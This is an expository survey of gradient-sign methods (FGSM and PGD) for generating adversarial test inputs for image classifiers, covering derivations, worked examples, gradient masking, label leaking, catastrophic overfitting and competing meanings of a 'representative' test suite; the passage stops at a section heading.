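# Gradient-sign methods for generating adversarial test inputs, and how representative those inputs are

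## Gradient-made test inputs and the charge that they are unrepresentative

Gradient-sign methods generate test inputs for a machine-learning classifier. Each starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and changes it slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If the method succeeds, the classifier mislabels the changed input. The best known are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the change in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes it in many small steps. Machine-learning researchers devised both as attacks. Software engineers later adopted them to generate test cases, and some have complained that neither method produces representative samples. How serious this complaint is depends on what "representative" means.

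### Basic concepts

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the output fits the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If a model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.20.

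Training lowers a model's average loss over a collection of labelled examples. The training algorithm computes a gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient-sign methods instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They pointed out that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, can also compute the input gradient with little computation.

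The original, correctly classified input is the seed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, here to any single pixel. An image stored at 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to answer differently to two images that differ by less than that. Budgets are often larger in practice; Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as an example. Within the budget, an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the task as

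$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where x is the seed, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and S the set of allowed perturbations.

A test case is any perturbed version of a seed. If the model gives it a wrong label, the test case fails and is called an adversarial example, and the wrong label is its adversarial label. A test case can fail without being at the maximum, and a single seed can have a great many failing test cases around it. The test pool is everything a generator produces, and the test suite is the limited subset that the testers keep.

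Defending a model against such small changes has proved hard. Rando and colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved". *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on RobustBench, a benchmark for models' resistance to adversarial examples, has levelled off in recent years.

### Testing a program and testing a learned model

When a test exposes a bug in an ordinary program, a programmer patches the code and runs the test again to confirm the fix. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) remark in *RobOT*, which introduced a testing framework of that name, that such a test needs no justification, because patching the bug improves the program as long as the patch breaks nothing else. A neural network has no faulty line to patch, so developers add the failing test cases, with their correct labels, to the training data and train the model further.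 The value of a failing test case then depends on how the retrained model handles other inputs.

*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure the testing-retraining pipeline. A generator makes test cases from seeds, and a selection rule picks a suite from them. The developers retrain the model on the suite and the original training data, then compare its robust accuracy before and after. Robust accuracy is the share of a stated set of perturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the set. In the RobOT experiments, the set held 10,000 FGSM examples and 10,000 PGD examples for each of four image datasets, so gradient-sign methods generated the inputs used to measure robust accuracy as well as some of the suites. RobOT repeats the pipeline, generating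 new test cases against each retrained model, until robust accuracy reaches a level set by the user.

A suite used to retrain a model cannot also measure its robustness, because a network can memorise the samples it trains on. A retrained model that passes its own suite gives only what Wang, Wei and colleagues call "a false sense of robustness". Testers therefore measure on other samples. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) kept a random 10% of each adversarial dataset out of retraining for this purpose. Such a split detects a model that has memorised individual images, but it is less useful for detecting one that has learned to resist only one generator, since both parts of the dataset come from the same source.

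In much of the testing literature, labelling limits the size of a suite. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe experts labelling every selected input by hand, on a very limited budget. Gradient-sign test cases avoid most of that work because each keeps the label of its seed. Computing time and the loss of ordinary accuracy limit the suite instead, since retraining on more adversarial examples makes a model worse on unperturbed inputs. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that researchers usually hold the suite to a tenth of the training set or accept a loss of no more than 1% in ordinary accuracy. The loss varies with the dataset. When Wang, Chen and colleagues retrained on a tenth of their attack-made test cases, accuracy fell from 90.39% to 90.13% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles),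 but from 88.84% to 87.13% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a loss of more than 1%. The pool of test cases also grows quickly. RobOT's own generator made 24,864 for SVHN in twenty minutes, more than three times the limit of one tenth of the 73,257 training images.

### The charge

The charge comes from the same 2024 paper by Haipeng Wang, Zhengyuan Wei, Qilin Zhou and Wing Kwong Chan, which *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* accepted that July. Their argument starts from the conflict between a generator that easily fills a large pool and a suite that has to stay small. Developers don't have time to build many suites, retrain on each and keep the best, so they need a rule for choosing the "more representative" test cases beforehand, even among those made from one seed.

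Wang, Wei and colleagues then review existing techniques and find no such rule in the gradient-sign methods. They write that FGSM adds perturbations to individual seeds without distinguishing between the effects of the resulting test cases, and that PGD adds a series of perturbations "without any selection or discrimination of intermediate perturbed sample versions".

The charge that these inputs are unrepresentative means different things for FGSM and PGD. FGSM makes only one sample per seed for a given budget, so the complaint can only be that nobody compares the results from different seeds. PGD produces a sequence of samples for each seed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded that sequence over 20 steps for 3,000 images per model, and notes that standard evaluation considers only the final sample. The earlier samples, some of which may already fail, are discarded without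 being compared.

The passage is part of a survey of rival techniques that leads up to the paper's own tool, Clover. Clover ranks test cases by contextual confidence, the mean probability that the model gives a test case's adversarial label across that case's close neighbours. The survey criticises nearly every competitor, including RobOT, but it acknowledges that FGSM and PGD easily produce "hard" adversarial examples, which the model mislabels with a confidence of, say, 99.99%. So the charge is not that their test inputs are weak.

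The survey also doesn't use a single standard of what is representative. Coverage-based testing searches for inputs that activate neurons earlier inputs left inactive. Wang, Wei and colleagues write that this approach in essence treats a test case as more representative the more of the network it covers, but they use the word differently when they build Clover.

### Four meanings of "representative"

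A tester who wants a "representative" test suite for a classifier that reads road signs from photographs could be asking for at least four different things.

One meaning, which can be called worst-case representativeness, is that a sample should show the worst the model does near its seed. For a photograph of a stop sign, this is the image within the budget for which the model gives "stop" the lowest probability, and it solves the maximisation above. The reasoning behind RobOT fits this meaning. Wang, Chen and colleagues reason that a test case with a higher loss is a stronger adversarial example and therefore more helpful in retraining.

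Wang, Wei and colleagues use a different notion, which might be called local representativeness, in which a test case should stand for the samples close around it. Suppose the model reads a perturbed stop sign as "speed limit", and reads nearly every slightly altered copy of that image the same way. Then that one image can represent all of them. Formally, a suite A simulates a pool P if every test case left out of A lies within a small distance δ of some test case in A, with δ much smaller than ε, and the model returns similar probabilities for both. Retraining on the kept test case should then correct the model on its neighbour as well, and the tester can use the saved effort elsewhere. They offer this as an intuition, and concede that nobody can check the relation efficiently over a large pool. Their score is an approximation that takes less computation.

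A sample can meet the worst-case demand without meeting the local one. In the authors' example, which uses made-up numbers, the model returns identical probabilities, and hence the same loss, for two test cases from the same seed. Three neighbours of one test case receive probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 for the wrong label, a mean of 0.57, while the mean for the neighbours of the other is 0.82. If the shared loss were the highest anywhere near the seed, both samples would meet the worst-case demand, but one of them would still represent its surroundings poorly.

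Coverage of failures is a property of the whole suite. Suppose the sign reader mistakes stop signs for speed limits, confuses left arrows with right arrows and overlooks faded signs. A suite covers these failures if it holds at least one example of each. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, observe that many mispredicted inputs fail from the same cause, which makes a plain count of failures misleading. They group similar mispredicted inputs into clusters and count each cluster as one fault. Zhang and colleagues also use a cluster count, alongside the plain one. Treating each cluster as one cause is an assumption, and the count is only as good as the clustering. A suite could meet the worst-case demand without covering the failures. For example, a hundred stop signs, each perturbed to the highest loss within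 its budget, may all be read as speed limits, giving a hundred failures but perhaps only one fault.

Even around one seed, the worst sample is a good guide to the loss at other peaks but not to where those peaks are. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ran it from each point until the loss levelled off. The peaks had very similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Distant peaks may still share a cause.

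Comparisons of whole test suites also provide some evidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues retrained models on FGSM and PGD examples, then tested them on cases from three coverage-based generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Robust accuracy was lower than on FGSM and PGD examples by an average of 18.64%, 26.41% and 23.09%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the models classified only 14% to 19% of the new test cases correctly. They conclude that examples from attacks alone are insufficient. However, because the test sets differ, part of the drop may come from harder inputs rather than from kinds of failure missing from the FGSM and PGD examples.

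The remaining requirement is that the suite resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A sign reader in a delivery van encounters stop signs every day and tram crossings occasionally, sometimes in rain, at dusk or covered in mud, and an operationally representative suite keeps roughly those proportions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, borrow the term "operational profile" from software reliability for a probability distribution over all possible inputs that describes how people will use the software. They cite an older finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software systems would take 5,000 years of ordinary running to appear. Testers who spend their budget on such bugs do little for the user. Even a realistic image may be unrepresentative, because it may be very rare in use.

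Gradient-sign suites look weak by this measure. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves described their examples as inputs "unlikely to occur naturally" that expose flaws in the model's decision function, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues call adversarial inputs mostly unrealistic. But a suite drawn faithfully from the operational profile finds few failures, because most everyday inputs do not cause them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this inefficiency and propose using the loss gradient to find failures faster. They exclude malicious attackers, arguing that a probability distribution is a poor model of what an attacker will do. When an attacker does choose the inputs, the worst-case image may be exactly what the model receives in use, so the same test input can be both representative and likely to expose a failure.

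Software testers often judge whether inputs are representative by the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues describe a suite as a "small representative set" of inputs that achieves the testing objective, and they distinguish three objectives: exposing faults, estimating the model's accuracy in use, and guiding retraining. They tested 15 selection metrics in 1,640 experimental scenarios covering all three. Metrics that favour varied inputs gave better estimates of accuracy than metrics designed for estimating it, and metrics designed for retraining were also outperformed by others. A rule that picks representative test cases for one purpose may therefore do poorly at another. Wang, Wei and colleagues are concerned with retraining.

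## The single-step method

### Derivation

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes finding the highest loss within the budget as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. FGSM simplifies the problem by replacing the loss around the seed with a linear approximation, whose maximum within the budget has a simple formula.

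Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at the seed, and gᵢ its entry for coordinate i. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Changing one coordinate uses up none of another's allowance, which means the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|, and the solution is

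$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

For an input with two coordinates, a gradient of (0.8, −0.2) and a budget of 0.1 per coordinate, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the approximate loss by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.100. Scaling the raw gradient until its largest entry reaches 0.1 gives the step (0.1, −0.025), which raises the approximate loss by only 0.08 + 0.005 = 0.085 because it uses a quarter of the second coordinate's budget. The raw gradient would be the best direction if the budget instead limited the straight-line length of the perturbation.

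The gain is a sum over all coordinates, so it grows with their number even though no single coordinate changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues write it as εmn for a linear model with n weights of average size m. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose every gradient entry has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. Each value then adds only about 0.0003 to the loss, but together they add 0.96, enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.34. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their expected gain is zero, and their combined effect on this loss is typically less than 0.02.

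For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the true worst case, because the loss always rises with a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM samples with ε = 0.25.

The 2014 paper "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a maxout network (built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM samples at ε = 0.25, with a mean confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, with a mean probability of 96.6% for the wrong labels. These budgets were generous. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the brightness range, about eight times 8/255. The paper defends it on the ground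 that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applied to preprocessed values, so it can't be compared directly with a budget on pixel brightness.

### Variants

The targeted form aims at a particular wrong label. It steps against the gradient of that label's loss, which makes the label more probable:

$$x_{\text{test}} = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

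In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used either the label with the lowest predicted probability or a random one as the target.

Pixels also have a valid range, usually 0 to 1, and implementations clip values outside it. In the example above, if the first pixel were already at full brightness, it could not increase, and only the second pixel's gain of 0.02 would remain. The clipped sample still solves the linear problem, because the tighter limits also apply to each pixel separately.

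Kurakin and colleagues also tried raw-gradient variants, which keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. One divides the gradient by its largest entry, as in the worked example. The other divides it by its Euclidean length, so ε limits the length of the whole perturbation. On an image with thousands of pixels, the same ε then allows a far smaller change to most pixels.

With a random start, the method moves the input randomly before computing the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version called R+FGSM. It shifts every coordinate up or down at random by α, which is smaller than ε, and then takes a sign step of length ε − α from the new point, so the total change can't exceed ε. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) instead draws the starting point uniformly from the whole allowed region, takes a step of length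 α and clips the result back to the region. Both versions need only one gradient, but they give a different sample on each run.

### Curvature

FGSM is guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. In a real network the gradient varies, so the linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the shortfall on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the image classifier Inception v3. For 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after a one-step attack towards the least likely label with the highest loss an iterated attack could find. For the ordinary model, the one-step loss was on average 19% of the iterated loss. Some of the gap arises because the targeted attack raises the loss on the correct label only indirectly. But the iterated attack may miss the true maximum, so the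 real ratio could be lower.

Yet the same one-step attack, at ε = 16/256, made the model mislabel 69.6% of 10,000 images. Two steps raised this to 86.3%. A one-step sample can thus cause an error without being close to the worst case, so a high error rate is poor evidence that FGSM samples represent the worst case.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradient when the gradient gives little indication of where the loss is high, even though high-loss inputs exist nearby. FGSM then produces harmless test cases, and the model appears robust.

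Training on one-step samples can cause this. Training lowers the model's loss on whatever FGSM produces, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that this can happen in two ways. The model can lower its loss throughout the allowed region, which makes it robust, or it can develop sharp curves in the loss around each seed, so that the gradient there leads to a harmless sample. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum.

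They found it in an Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step samples. The one-step attack caused errors on only 26.6% of images. With a random start, the error rate was 64.8%, higher than the 58.3% for an attack that computed two gradients but started at the seed. For the first move, a random direction was more useful than the model's gradient. The gradient pointed the wrong way, but the loss around the seeds was not flat, since the average gradient was larger than in the ordinary model (0.17 against 0.10).

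A low failure rate under FGSM therefore has two possible explanations, and a tester can tell them apart by adding a random start or using samples made on a different model. The Inception v3 model above mislabelled 36.3% of the one-step samples made on a related network, Inception v4, compared with 26.6% of those made on itself. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the average loss on FGSM and PGD samples. The two losses ended up far apart at ε = 8/255 for a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, but stayed close for a PGD-trained network.

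Ordinary models show a milder form of the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that a random start raised the error rate of every model they tested, including those trained without adversarial examples. They infer that the loss is generally less smooth near the data.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a model trained on FGSM samples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found this on ImageNet, where such a model correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM samples at ε = 8/255 but only 76.6% of the original images. They define a label as leaked if the model classifies a sample correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassifies the corresponding sample when the attack did not.

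They believe that one-step methods change images in such a simple and predictable way that the model learns to recognise the change. When they trained and tested with the least-likely-label form instead, accuracy was 77.3% on the original images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account. It reports the same effect in models whose training samples were made without the true labels. It suggests that after one-step training, a small step along the gradient's sign can lower the loss. On that view, label leaking is closely related to gradient masking.

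Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction when measuring robustness. This changes nothing for software testers, because they start from correctly classified seeds, whose predicted and true labels are the same. The least-likely-label form, however, gives them a different sample. Wang and colleagues used FGSM examples in their robustness measurements for RobOT. Label leaking is a reason to read such figures cautiously when the model has also trained on FGSM examples.

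### Catastrophic overfitting

A model training on one-step samples can lose its resistance to iterated attacks almost at once. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion with ε = 8/255, it happened around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy on PGD samples fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, but accuracy on FGSM samples rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who checked only FGSM samples would have thought the model had improved.

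Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 when the loss is linear within the budget and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM works early in training because the network is still close to linear on this scale, and it stops working when the network no longer is.

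The start and the length of the step both matter, as Wong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Starting point in training | Step length | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on PGD samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

They suspected that the random start helps by exposing the model to more varied perturbations. Apart from clipping, plain FGSM moves every coordinate by exactly ε, so its samples lie at corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by moving PGD perturbations to the corners as well. Models trained this way reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so samples from the interior were unnecessary. The perturbations only needed to reach a corner with a high enough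 loss. This supports the worst-case meaning of "representative", at least for training that generates new samples for every batch of images.

A random start followed by clipping may help because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did nearly as well as the random-start version, at 45.35% against 45.60%, when training stopped before any collapse. Random-start models still collapsed at ε = 10/255, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. In experiments in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), models trained on images with large gradients were the first to collapse as the step got longer, which is a reason to fit the step length to each seed image.

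*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" samples whose loss falls after the FGSM step, although the derivation predicts that it should rise. A few of these samples appear before the collapse and are an early sign of it. Comparing the loss before and after the step is enough to detect one.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' older idea that the model recognises the perturbation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the model's parameters instead. In Pan's run, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell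 from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and a repeat with more frequent measurements showed that the drop took 75 batches. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. Along the way, the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, which gave the training algorithm almost no signal of the problem.

To prevent the collapse, Pan resets the parameters to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops. The reset worked in every run of a training method designed for that purpose. Without it, half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too. Pan also measured up to 86% robust accuracy under three-step PGD on a model that ten-step PGD had broken, so an iterated attack can also miss the collapse if it is too weak.

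The best modern one-step training methods are nonetheless competitive. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods, using one network per dataset. On CIFAR-10, three one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, after 2,600 to 2,940 seconds of training. PGD training with averaged parameters reached 50.49% after 7,027 seconds. The one-step methods use better starting points or add terms to the training loss, but some remain unreliable. NuAT, one of the three, fell to 14.41% on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, compared with 26.90% for PGD training.

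### What a tester could select

FGSM produces no intermediate samples, so Wang and colleagues' criticism of it can only concern the choice of seed, starting point or step length. In the targeted form, the tester also chooses the target label.

FGSM doesn't specify which seeds to perturb. If testers perturb every image in a dataset and keep all the results, the suite has the same mix of subjects as the dataset. If they keep only the failing test cases, the mix probably shifts towards seeds that the model was already close to misclassifying, because a small rise in the loss makes these fail. Testers make this selection after running FGSM, and a different selection rule could correct the shift.

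With random starts, a tester can run the method several times from each seed and keep the sample with the highest loss, or keep several that fail in different ways. Each additional run requires another gradient computation.

Trying different step lengths takes even less computation, because the sign of the gradient at the seed stays the same. The tester computes it once, then evaluates the model at several points x + t sign(g), with t between 0 and ε. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise steadily with t, and the full step would give the highest loss. The only new information from the search would then be the shortest step at which the test case fails.

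With curvature, a shorter step can do more damage. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example curvature reduces the gain from t to t − 8t². The full step of 0.1 then gains only 0.020, while a step of 0.0625 gains about 0.031. Something similar happens in practice. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 model with one-step least-likely-label samples of different sizes. Its accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8/255 but 29.5% at 16/255, so at least 2.3% of the images were misclassified only at the shorter step, and a tester who tried only the longer one would have missed them.

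The gap can be much wider after one-step training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes "decision boundary distortion", in which a model withstands the largest allowed perturbation but fails at a smaller one. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value, and recommend choosing ε at random for each training example. A test suite made at a single step length may therefore represent smaller perturbations badly, which is the criticism of FGSM with the most direct support.

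A search over ε is limited because all its samples lie on one line. When Goodfellow and colleagues traced this line for a handwritten 4, the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. Keeping many points from such a range would add test cases but no new kinds of failure. A wide range suggests that the failure is stable, but only in one direction, whereas contextual confidence averages over nearby samples in other directions. If the gradient at the seed is masked, the line may contain no failing samples, however finely the tester searches it. The tester then needs a different starting point or a new gradient computed along the way to find one.

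## The iterated method

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM's sign step, but takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient for each one, so the path can turn where the loss curves. How soon it has to turn depends on the model. Durgule attacked two small networks that had been trained on PGD samples of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The mean cosine between the gradients before and after the first step was 0.758 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2, so in the second network the old gradient was a poor guide after a single step.

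### The algorithm

The tester sets the budget ε, the step length α and the number of steps N. The method then runs as follows:

1. Start at the seed, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current sample.
3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the allowed region.
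5. Repeat from line 2 until N steps are complete, then return the last sample.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and xᵗ for the sample after t steps,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

When the budget applies to each coordinate separately, projection is clipping. If a pixel has the value 0.50 in the seed and ε is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 ends at 0.53. PGD has "descent" in its name because optimisation methods usually minimise something, and PGD minimises the negative of the loss. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the network's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as FGSM.

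Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, described an early version, the basic iterative method. The method starts at the seed and changes each pixel by 1/255 per step. With ε counted in units of 1/255, the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule by judgement, so that a pixel could reach the edge of the allowed region without too much computation.

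Across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step method halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 model even at the smallest values of ε. Accuracy then stayed about level until ε reached 32/255. The basic iterative method caused more errors than the one-step method at every ε below 48/255, but it did not improve at larger values. The one-step method does better at very large ε because it adds so much noise that even people cannot recognise the images, so its errors there are uninformative.

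Kurakin and colleagues also iterated the targeted form, aiming at the label with the lowest predicted probability, because they wanted more interesting mistakes. ImageNet has many similar labels, so an untargeted attack may only change one breed of sled dog into another. A suite of untargeted test cases may likewise contain mostly confusions between similar labels.

Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point. They saw no benefit in several starts per image during training, since the method draws a new one each time the image comes up again. The settings in these experiments differ considerably:

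| Experiment | Start | ε | α | Steps | Steps × α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | Seed | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Random | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | Random | 0.1 | 0.025 | 20 | 5ε |

The last column gives the farthest that any coordinate can move. A coordinate that starts at the seed must move ε to reach the edge of its range, while one that starts at a random point may have to cross the whole range, which is up to 2ε wide.

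### A worked example

Take an input with two coordinates, and let a and b be the changes to them, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the loss exceeds its value at the seed by

$$2a + b - 30ab$$

Raising either coordinate alone increases the loss, but the last term cancels the increase if both rise together. The gradient is (2 − 30b, 1 − 30a).

At the seed this is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both coordinates by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.3, but the true gain at (0.1, 0.1) is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. PGD from the same point with α = 0.05 takes a different path:

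| Step | Sample (a, b) | Gain | Gradient at the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.075 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.20 | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.05) | 0.30 | (3.5, −2) |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.40 | (5, −2) |

After one step, the gradient entry for b has changed sign, so b starts moving in the opposite direction. From the second step on, each gradient step would increase a further, but the projection keeps it at 0.1. At (0.1, −0.1), every further step leaves the allowed region, and the projection returns it to the same point. No allowed point has a higher gain, so PGD has found the worst case.

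A run that starts at (−0.08, 0.09) ends at a different point. The gradient at the start is (−0.7, 3.4), and the first step, after projection, lands on (−0.1, 0.1). The gradient there again points out of the region, so the run stays at that point. It is a local maximum with a gain of 0.20, half that of the global maximum.

With very small steps, every starting point where b exceeds a by more than 1/30 leads to this lower maximum. Those points fill about 35% of the allowed region, so a single random start would miss the worst case about one time in three. Five random starts would all miss it only 0.5% of the time.

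Testers who use restarts usually keep only the sample with the highest loss, here (0.1, −0.1). This does not hurt a search for the worst case, but it may reduce coverage of failures. Suppose the model mislabels any sample with a gain above 0.15. It then mislabels both maxima, which change the input in opposite directions and may receive different wrong labels. Five starts reach both maxima about 88% of the time, so the tester usually discards a failing test case that has already been computed. Wang and colleagues complained that PGD does not compare the samples along its path. Keeping only one sample from all the restarts also leaves the end points of the other paths unused.

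### What many restarts find

In the example, one maximum is twice as high as the other. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 random starts per image and reached maxima that were much closer in height. This held for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and for both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD samples. No run ended at an outlying loss, and the loss rose similarly across runs, levelling off after a few steps.

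The peaks were as widely scattered as random points, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost always within about 3° of a right angle, so the perturbations from different starts were about as unrelated in direction as random ones. Some pointed partly against the gradient at the seed, so FGSM could not have reached them at any step length.

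Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. In the two-coordinate example, the gain halfway between the maxima is 0, which is also its average over the region. The maxima of a real network may therefore lie in a broad area of high loss, unlike the separate peaks in the example.

These results support treating PGD inputs as representative of the worst case. If 100,000 runs end at nearly the same loss, the final loss of one run is a good estimate of the highest loss that gradient-based methods can reach. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no method restricted to gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima, but they accept that isolated ones may exist.

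Similar losses do not guarantee the same verdict on a test case, because a small difference in loss can separate a correct label from a wrong one. The accuracy of their PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 kept falling as the search grew:

| Steps | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Gradient-based attacks also missed some failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues with a strong variant of PGD and with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The model kept 90.57% accuracy against the PGD variant and 88.56% against Square Attack, so the PGD variant failed to find existing failing test cases within the budget for at least 2% of the images. Square Attack equalled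 or beat every gradient attack in the comparison on all nine MNIST models, although it was usually weaker on CIFAR-10.

The restart study is less informative about coverage of failures. It shows that a single returned sample is one of a great many maxima around its seed, but it does not show that those maxima are different failures, because losses, distances and angles do not identify the adversarial label. To find out, a tester would have to record which wrong label the model assigns at each maximum, or cluster the failing samples.

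### Step count, step length and momentum

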